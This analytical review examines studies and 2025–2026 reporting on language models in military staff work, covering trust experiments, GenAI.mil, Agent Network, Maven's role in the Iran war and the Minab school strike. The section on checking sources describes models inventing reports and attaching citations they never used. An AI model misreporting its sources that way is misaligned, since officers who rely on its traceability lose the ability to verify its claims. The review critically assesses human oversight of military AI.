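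Their main finding is that 14.6% of the answers (35 of 240) looked good but showed little of their basis. These answers scored high on surface quality, the average of plausibility, comprehension support and actionability, but low on grounding transparency. The two scores correlated at 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Beyond Accuracy*, a poster on the same project by Watson, Yankey and colleagues, calls surface quality "only weakly predictive" of grounding, but "moderately" would be fairer. The 14.6% figure adds little to the correlation. If the researchers divided the answers at the middle score on each scale, a correlation of 0.54 would by itself put about 16% of them in the group with high surface quality and low grounding transparency.

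Nias and colleagues promise a taxonomy of failures in their abstract, but their results describe only this one in detail. They also warn about plausible, actionable answers that communicate little uncertainty. They print no sample answers, but the assistant that Price and colleagues tested gave one that fits both descriptions. It placed the main entrance on the side of the site where there was water. A guard could act on that answer at once, and the detail that the entrance was "adjacent to the primary access road" makes it sound as if it came from a map. The assistant had only a general description of the site, and at other times its answers indicated that it lacked the entrance's location.

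A rater would need a map to discover that the answer was false, though not to notice the missing source. Project Comprehension had no equivalent way to check answers. The raters judged how a decision-maker would probably interpret each answer, not whether it was correct, so a well-explained recommendation to fire on a friendly ship could score highly on every label. The method therefore measures how a model's writing comes across, but doesn't show whether anyone would act on it.

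The questions about engaging or withdrawing are close to what a ship's captain might ask, although the researchers did not try to reproduce naval doctrine. They do not name the model or state the raters' qualifications, so the scores are weak evidence about any current model or about how naval officers would read its answers.

The researchers also have a stake in the subject. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work, and Howard University's *Howard's Human-Centered AI Institute Bridges Disciplines to Make AI Work for Humans* describes the same team building a chatbot with an augmented-reality display for naval officers. They have piloted it with students in calm and stressful simulations. The chatbot searches military documents before answering, so a finding that answers need clearer sources favours its design. However, Nias and colleagues recommend testing whether such designs improve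 transparency.

### Soldiers with and without deepCOM

deepCOM is a language-model tool for intelligence analysts. An analyst types a question in German and receives an answer with its sources. The tool also shortens each paragraph of a report to about a sentence and labels the people, places, organisations and times it mentions.

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) tested deepCOM on 29 students from an intelligence master's programme, all serving soldiers aged 20 to 33. Fourteen used deepCOM, and 15 used the same interface with a keyword search and no AI functions.

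Both groups had 30 minutes to prepare a briefing for a military leader on the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They worked from 50 news articles, some in French, Russian, Arabic or Persian. Every article contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", but only about a third were directly useful. The soldiers spent 25 minutes answering factual questions, citing at least one source for each answer, and five minutes judging how likely various claims were. Seven experienced analysts, who had no AI functions and no time limit, supplied the standard for marking.

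| | With deepCOM | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Score on factual questions | 18.2 | 11.5 |
| Distance from the experts' probabilities (lower is better) | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Distance from the experts' confidence | 1.09 | 1.04 |

The soldiers with deepCOM scored 59% higher on the factual questions, and their probabilities were about 18% closer to the experts'. Both differences were statistically significant, though the second only narrowly.

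The soldiers also rated their confidence in their own judgments, given the quality of the information, as low, medium or high. The two groups did not differ significantly, and both were less confident than the experts. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that the time limit made everyone feel they had missed something. Reassuringly, the tool did not inflate confidence, though soldiers whose judgments had improved had some reason to be more confident. Because the question concerned the soldiers' own judgments, the answers don't measure trust in deepCOM.

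The tool helped most clearly with questions that had short factual answers, such as "insurgents" or "between 100 and 400". Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks as questions become more complex and ambiguous, but the evidence for this is weaker. On one of the complex tasks, the average was 1.7 with deepCOM and 1.0 without, but the groups were too small to show whether the difference was real. Two of the three complex tasks also came late, when many soldiers were running out of time.

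deepCOM's search showed a more serious weakness on two trick questions, both of which it answered wrongly. One asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the right answer was "none". The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without poison gas, and "nothing" was an acceptable answer. Nitzl and colleagues explain that the search always finds a passage that could answer the question, so it fails to abstain.

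These questions resemble the planted errors that a good trial of battle plans would need. Soldiers using deepCOM saw a wrong answer and had the articles to check it against, but they were working to a deadline. Nitzl and colleagues do not discuss how many soldiers repeated the wrong answers, which would have been the most useful result for judging trust.

Some evidence suggests that soldiers noticed other errors. Three had planned to use the labels to find relevant articles but gave up, for example because the tool had labelled people as places. The group still rated the automatic summaries 4.2 out of 5 for military analysis. The soldiers distrusted one function without rejecting the rest, which is the functional specificity that Lee and See recommended.

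Nitzl and colleagues also infer that the tool could save time, because the experts took an average of 3 hours 49 minutes and the soldiers took 30 minutes. But the researchers stopped the soldiers after 30 minutes whether or not they had the tool, so the comparison doesn't support that inference.

Of the three studies, only this one measures the person and the model together. Its questions resemble those a commander asks an intelligence staff, such as who carried out an attack, how many people it harmed and how likely the rival explanations are. The articles included conflicting accounts, since the American and Russian governments explained the gas differently. But a real staff would have far more than 50 published articles, and the study covered only one event.

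One of the four authors, Sascha Krstanovic, works for the German AI company Aleph Alpha. The paper declares no conflict of interest and calls deepCOM proprietary without naming its maker, so readers can't tell whether his employer had a stake in the result.

### A Brazilian system that works offline

Many headquarters can't use the most capable commercial models because they would have to send secret documents and images over outside networks. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a system for air operations that runs without an internet connection, and tested it on a laptop. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of documents for relevant passages and a language model answers from those passages.

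1. The software splits manuals into overlapping passages of up to 1,024 tokens and records the title and page number of each.
2. For a diagram, one program reads the printed labels and numbers, and a small model that accepts images writes a description. The software stores both with the surrounding text.
3. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds the 20 passages closest to it in meaning.
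4. A second program compares each of these with the question more carefully and keeps at most five.
5. The language model answers from those passages, with instructions to cite its sources.

The search uses an image model's description of each diagram, not the diagram itself. If the model miscounts the reflectors on a radar, the answer may repeat the mistake. The analyst can use the page number to find the original drawing and correct the mistake.

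Analysts can also change how the system answers by leaving a comment with a thumbs-down, which becomes a rule for later answers. When a reviewer asked for numbered lists, the system began using them within two turns. A complaint about too many caveats would also become a rule, and could make the system sound more certain than it should.

Dantas and colleagues checked correctness with ten multiple-choice questions on electromagnetic waves and antennas, from the Brazilian Air Force manual for identifying radars and other electronic targets. Four of the force's image analysts took the test with the manual open. The table shows the system's results with Qwen 2.5, the model the researchers preferred.

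| | Right out of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 10 | 26 |
| Analyst 2 | 10 | 42 |
| Analyst 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Analyst 4 | 8 | 15 |
| System, giving only a letter | 8 | 7.1 |
| System, with a short justification | 8 | 20.3 |

According to the abstract, the system "matches the human score (8/10)", but the analysts averaged 9.5 and only the lowest-scoring one got eight. The abstract also compares the system's time of 7.1 minutes with the analysts' average of 26.5, but the system's time is for single-letter answers, which give an analyst no reasoning to trace. When the system included the justification that Dantas and colleagues consider essential for auditing, it took longer than the analyst with the same score.

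With only ten questions, a score of eight is also compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The score does not show that the retrieval worked, either. The physics of waves and antennas is in many textbooks, so the model may have learned it in training, and the researchers did not run the test without the manual. They report no separate test of diagram reading and no count of how often the cited passages supported the answers.

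Dantas and colleagues had four analysts write a reconnaissance report by hand, without the assistant, and rate the workload. The analysts gave mental demand an average of 6 out of 7, which Dantas and colleagues argue strongly supports the case for their assistant. The rating shows that the work is hard, but an assistant can add to the work, and the one that Price and colleagues tested did not reduce workload. Dantas and colleagues plan to have the same analysts repeat the task with the assistant and rate their trust in it.

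So far, the study measures the model and the users separately. The researchers designed the system they tested, with funding from the Brazilian Air Force, though they call the work a pilot and its results indicative. A commander would have little reason to ask the exam questions. An analyst might need the answers to identify a radar, but the commander would want to know what the radar's presence means for the flight plan.

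### Checking an answer against its source

Suppose a language model writes that the enemy brigade will move south tonight and cites Report 14. An officer opens the report.

| What went wrong | What the officer finds |
|---|---|
| The model invented Report 14 | No such report |
| The report is real but describes a different brigade | A passage that doesn't support the claim |
| The report records fuel trucks joining the brigade, and the model wrongly inferred a move tonight | A genuine passage about fuel trucks |
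| The enemy staged the fuel trucks as a deception | A genuine passage about fuel trucks |
| The search missed Report 15, which places the brigade's bridging company still in its depot | Nothing that points to Report 15 |
| The model guessed "south" and attached a suitable report afterwards | A passage that seems to support the claim |

Opening the source reliably exposes the first two errors, which are common enough to justify the effort. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes tests in which even the most advanced models invented material and mixed doctrinal terms with commentary. An officer with the manual open could tell the two apart. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites an evaluation of systems that search for sources, in which only 51.5% of the cited statements were fully supported.

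The fuel-truck example is harder because the passage is real and the officer has to judge what follows from it. Models can differ from people on such judgments. According to Air University, a 2025 thesis by Andrew Keith compared ChatGPT and DeepSeek with a team of human researchers who had classified the political objectives of past wars. ChatGPT agreed with the team in 60% of cases and DeepSeek in 53%. Confirming every date and battle in such an answer would not establish whether the classification was right.

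An omission has no citation for the analyst to check. The software in the Brazilian system keeps five passages for the model, so if a rule is in one of them and its exception is in the sixth, the model never receives the exception. The analyst can then follow the citation to the correct page and still apply the rule wrongly.

A model may also cite a document that played no part in its answer. As *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) explains, it can answer from what it learned in training and then attach a document that happens to fit. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites research that put the share of such citations in retrieval systems at up to 57%. If the document supports the claim, the officer still has good evidence for it. But the record of how the model reached its answer is false, so Perry's proposed traceability score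 would have to distinguish documents the model used from documents it only cited. That is difficult at present. *Cited but Unused* (2026) presents a detector for the problem but reports that it isn't accurate enough to deploy.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, also found that even random citations raise trust in a chatbot's answers. Trust was lower among people who checked the citations, perhaps partly because suspicious people are more likely to check.

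A staff with little time will also miss many of the errors that checking could expose. Suppose a four-page assessment contains 60 cited claims, six of them unsupported, and the staff has time to check 12. If it picks them at random, it will find about one of the six on average and has a 25% chance of finding none. It would do better to start with the claims that would change the order if false.

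## Language models in daily military use, 2025 to 2026

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website where almost its entire workforce of service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial language models for sensitive but unclassified work. Researchers at the time were testing language models on a few dozen people per study. The workforce uses the site mostly for office work. Advice on operations comes mainly from other systems, such as the Maven Smart System, which American forces used in the 2026 war with Iran.

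### From 80,000 users to more than a million

About 80,000 people in the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) used generative AI before GenAI.mil launched. The platform passed one million users within two months, according to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. DefenseScoop (2026) reported 1.2 million users in April. The total was 1.7 million by the end of August, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

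Officials disagree about how many of these people use it regularly. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, claimed that 1.5 million people used AI every day (DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). In September, his deputy James Mazol put the number of near-daily users at about half a million (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The next day Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, spoke of up to two million users a week (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*), and Graham (2026) reported a similar figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. But Mazol had just said that only 1.7 million people had ever used the site, so either he and Stanley were counting different things or one of them was wrong.

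Mazol's figure of half a million fits the department's own data better than Michael's claim does. The Department of War (2026) reported tens of millions of prompts from over 1.6 million people in the first six months. Even 100 million prompts would average only about 62 per person, or two to three a week.

Michael's examples of use were writing a job description and drafting an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. He said he was talking about "the average employee", not the warfighters in Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. According to *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026), he divides the Pentagon's use of AI into office work, intelligence and warfighting. The user counts mostly describe office work, so they are poor evidence that commanders trust a model's advice about the enemy.

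Some units now use language models for more than drafting documents. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent (a program that carries out a task for its user) that a Pentagon team built with the 101st Airborne Division. That agent cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, and another agent cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The team's leader gave no error rates for either, so the figures show only that the work got faster.

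### What early users complained about

The launch confused many people. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) describes a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" that made one Army office suspect a hack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then told everyone to use AI daily and wrote that "it should be your teammate", the word that Perry warns officers against.

Users complained most about the lack of training. One senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the site until someone told him which tasks it was for. A reservist used it to write 60-day training plans, which he found acceptable, though they lacked doctrinal terms. He said the chatbot "feels like a friend" and warned that its answers might not be true or private. An infantry corporal was happier with the site, which he used to write his company's standard procedures. It covered points he had not thought of, but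 he stressed that users must check everything.

A defence official objected to Google's Gemini, the only model then on the site, because he believed it drew by default on stored copies of web pages. Users could switch this off, but a beginner would not know that the setting existed or why it mattered. Google reportedly marked this material with citations, which would help a user who opened them.

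Soldiers also asked whether they should use the site for a risk assessment for a rifle range or a weather analysis for a drone flight. A mistake in either could injure someone, although both look like paperwork. Whether a document is office work or operational advice therefore depends on how people use it, which cannot be determined from the number of users.

According to the launch story published by Joint Base San Antonio, the tool reminded users to double-check everything it provided. By June, Michael said, 50,000 people had signed up for training, about 3% of the users he claimed, and there was a waiting list. Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the department was offering free training on each model in August.

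### ChatGPT Mil and a second opinion

On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok to the site. ChatGPT Mil is for unclassified, document-heavy work, including planning, policy, logistics and administration. OpenAI does not train its models on the data.

Lopez, who writes for the Pentagon's news service, points out that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion". Comparing models should help when one makes a mistake that the others don't. But the models probably learned from much of the same text and may share its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three analysts who have read different reports.

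Mazol said the department will also put frontier models, the most advanced ones, on its secret and top-secret networks. A staff could then give a model reports on an enemy brigade's position, which the staff cannot put on GenAI.mil.

### Options within seconds

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands, and it is meant for operations from the start. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The agents do not select or strike targets on their own. The main contractors include Palantir, which built Maven, and a newer company, Lumbra.

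The announcement gives no accuracy figures. It describes rigorous testing "throughout development and fielding", so commanders may receive options before the testing is complete. It also doesn't specify how much of the supporting intelligence a commander will see beside each option. This matters because an agent that scans thousands of reports also filters some out.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) quotes a theoretical objection from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. Sikka argues that if a task needs more computation than this limit allows, the model cannot reliably get it right and will hallucinate.

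The argument is sound for a model that has to solve a very hard problem immediately. It is weaker for agents, which can write out long workings or pass a calculation to ordinary software. It also does not establish that any particular military task is too hard. For example, deciding whether three reports describe the same column of trucks may need little computation but a lot of knowledge about the enemy.

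Tracking how every agent performs is also a major challenge, a Pentagon intelligence security official told Defense One. The official did not work on Agent Network but was enthusiastic about agents. By then, users had built more than 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil. If the department examined 100 every working day, it would need about four years to examine 100,000, and people would keep building new ones during that time.

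### AI in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

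Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar data and other intelligence on a single map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, and another program ranks the aircraft or missiles that could strike them. Language models, added later, let staff ask questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and develop possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the model used for these functions. A statement that "AI" helped choose a target in Iran could therefore refer to any of several kinds of software.

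Accounts differ on how far, if at all, AI chose targets. The Washington Post reported that Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets and gave precise locations for them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Michael said in June that specialists still develop target lists "independent of AI", and that AI can help decide when to hit a target someone else has selected. Both accounts could be true if Michael meant lists prepared in advance and the Post meant targets that emerged during the fighting, but neither makes that distinction. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Central Command, said that humans kept the final decision on what to strike and when.

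The evidence is firmer for a less dramatic use, downgrading classified intelligence. This means lowering its classification so that more people may see it, usually after removing details that would reveal its source. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told lawmakers that AI tools rapidly downgraded highly classified intelligence during the conflict, according to National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*. Drone operators in the field then received it sooner.

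The published account of Conley's testimony does not give the time saved or identify the tools. CSIS describes a similar use in Maven, where a language model helps staff apply the rules for sharing intelligence with allies. A mistake could expose a source. It could also remove a caveat along with the secret material, so that a doubtful report looks reliable to a drone operator.

### The school at Minab

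On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. A UN-backed mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack.

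The Pentagon had not published its own investigation by late September. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had also delayed an intelligence review. Most public information about AI's role comes from a Bloomberg report based on unnamed officials, some of them involved in the investigation.

The site had once been part of a military compound. By about 2017, walls separated the school from the compound, and images from the next year showed a football field and children's markings. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

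The order for a huge opening assault left less time to check targets. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians, and no one from those teams reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The officials said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

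| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Weapons analysts identified Tomahawk fragments, and the UN-backed mission attributed the strike to the United States |
| The targeting database was out of date | Unnamed officials, supported by satellite images |
| Staff expected Maven to catch such errors | Unnamed officials only |
| Maven's software was at fault | Palantir says there is no evidence of this |
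| AI decided to attack the school | Not established |

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* presents heavy reliance on AI as a finding of the investigation, which is too strong a claim while the investigation remains unpublished. Despite its headline, The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* is more careful and notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack. The accounts also concern Maven as a whole and do not describe a language model giving anyone a false answer about the school.

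If the officials are right, staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. The West Point experiment did not test for such errors of omission. The staff's trust lacked what Lee and See called functional specificity. Maven was good at combining data, but staff also trusted it to do a check that Palantir says was not its responsibility.

The error was already in the database, so the old record might have led to the same strike without Maven. But staff in earlier conflicts could spend hours preparing a target list, and people familiar with the investigation said Maven helped cut much of that work to minutes. With more time, someone might have looked at a newer image.

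Palantir has since added tools that review the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The tools have already found some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter. They should help, but staff will still need to know how often the tools miss errors. Otherwise, staff may again treat the absence of a warning as approval.

### Whether people have time to check

On 16 September 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI shortens the time in which anyone can intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern extended beyond weapons that choose their own targets.

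If a system makes 60 recommendations an hour and one officer reviews them all, the officer has one minute for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the officer can check only six an hour, and the headquarters would need ten reviewers to check them all. If three of every 60 are wrong and the officer picks six at random each hour, the officer will examine a wrong one about once every three hours on average.

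The other 54 recommendations go unchecked. A headquarters can let them lapse or have the officer approve them anyway, and under either rule it could truthfully claim that a person approves every strike. If they lapse, the force loses some good opportunities. If the officer approves them, about 2.7 wrong ones an hour go through.

The pace in Iran was close to that of this example. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, or one every 86 seconds. This strike rate gives an idea of how many reviewers such a campaign needs. It doesn't show how long anyone had to review a target, because many people could have reviewed targets in parallel or before the war began.

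Supporters of Maven can reply that the software creates time for checking. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. At that ratio, a target that took 100 minutes would get three minutes of analysis. If software cut collection from 97 minutes to seven, staff could spend 93 minutes analysing the same target, or they could keep analysis at three minutes and process ten times as many targets.

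So commanders, not the speed of the software, determine how carefully people check its output, because they decide what to do with the time saved. The tenfold increase that CSIS reports suggests that the Americans used much of that time to strike more targets.

### What the weapons directive covers

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its January 2023 edition requires the department to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum time for review and does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must approve most weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action, once before development and again before fielding. It is unclear from public accounts of Maven and Agent Network whether the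 Pentagon changed the directive in 2026.

The directive is about weapons, so it has little bearing on advice. A program that suggests a target, or a chatbot that recommends a course of action, is not a weapon that selects and engages targets, provided an officer makes the choice. The assurance that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" therefore addresses the concern behind the directive, but not the concern that officers will approve its options without checking them.

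The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify a target, whether an analyst or a machine suggested it. But what is feasible depends partly on the time available, and a force that chooses a faster pace has less time to verify.

### Who decides what a military model will answer

Perry wanted military models to answer questions that public chatbots refuse. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who should set the limits. According to CSIS, their July 2025 contract restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace these restrictions with permission for "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) instead describes Anthropic as insisting on stricter guardrails, so the accounts differ over who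 wanted the change.

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully. OpenAI accepted broader terms for GenAI.mil, where safeguards are meant to support "all lawful uses", according to Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military*.

The Pentagon argues that elected governments and military law, not a supplier, should determine what soldiers may do. Anthropic holds that some uses need limits beyond the law. Neither contract determines how a model answers an officer's particular question. A model might refuse because of its training, a filter on the platform or a mistake. "Lawful" is also hard for a model to apply, because the lawfulness of a strike depends on facts about the target that may be missing from the prompt.

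The dispute also affects trust more directly. An officer who has learned where Maven's assistant tends to fail has learned the weaknesses of Claude, and that experience may no longer apply if Palantir installs another model behind the same interface. Michael has said the department will never again depend on one model. This protects it against a supplier's withdrawal, but staffs will have to test their tools each time the model changes.

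### Smaller staffs and lost skills

Officials who favour these systems say that people remain in charge. Melissa Johnson, an acquisition official at Special Operations Command, said AI is meant to enhance operators' judgment, not replace it. Her commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, supports using AI to identify targets in future but warned that troops "have to be very careful" with it in lethal operations. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that commanders have their own reasons to be cautious because they want to avoid friendly fire and civilian deaths.

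These systems appeal partly because a headquarters could do the same work with fewer people. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 people using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. But an exercise is easier than a war, and matching the larger cell's output does not prove that the smaller team caught as many mistakes.

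War on the Rocks argues for smaller staffs, which need less equipment, emit fewer signals and are harder for an enemy to find. It proposes cutting the jobs that produce information and keeping experienced officers who can challenge that information. It also warns that officers may defer to polished output they did not write, and that a staff may be unable to plan by hand when its network fails. It recommends testing a smaller staff at one headquarters first.

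That plan leaves open where the experienced officers will come from. Young officers learn to recognise a bad estimate partly by writing estimates and having a superior correct them. If software writes them all, the next generation might not be able to supervise it as well as the present one could. Some of GenAI.mil's first users similarly worried that troops would no longer learn to write their own documents. A force could test these predictions by regularly having staffs plan without the software.

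In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) argues that commanders should treat AI agents as subordinates rather than mere tools, qualify them on specific missions and accept the risk themselves. His experience comes from agents he runs in his basement to buy underpriced computer hardware, which is very different from combat. But he cites a useful result from tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, yet failed twice at one that takes ten seconds. Success at a hard task therefore does not show that a model can do easy ones, as a commander would expect it to with a lieutenant. A commander who judges a model as Perry suggests should test both.

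### What the Pentagon counts

Officials publicly cite the numbers of users, prompts and agents, and the hours saved. These figures show how much staff use the models, but not how much they rely on them. A clerk who requests a draft and discards it counts as a user, as does an officer who signs one without reading it. The closest thing to evidence on reliance in these accounts is a claim by unnamed officials, made to explain the Minab disaster, that staff had trusted Maven too much.

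GenAI.mil's logs might show the department how often people open a citation before copying an answer, and whether they do so less after months of use. People can open a citation without reading it, so the department would also need to test whether they catch planted errors.
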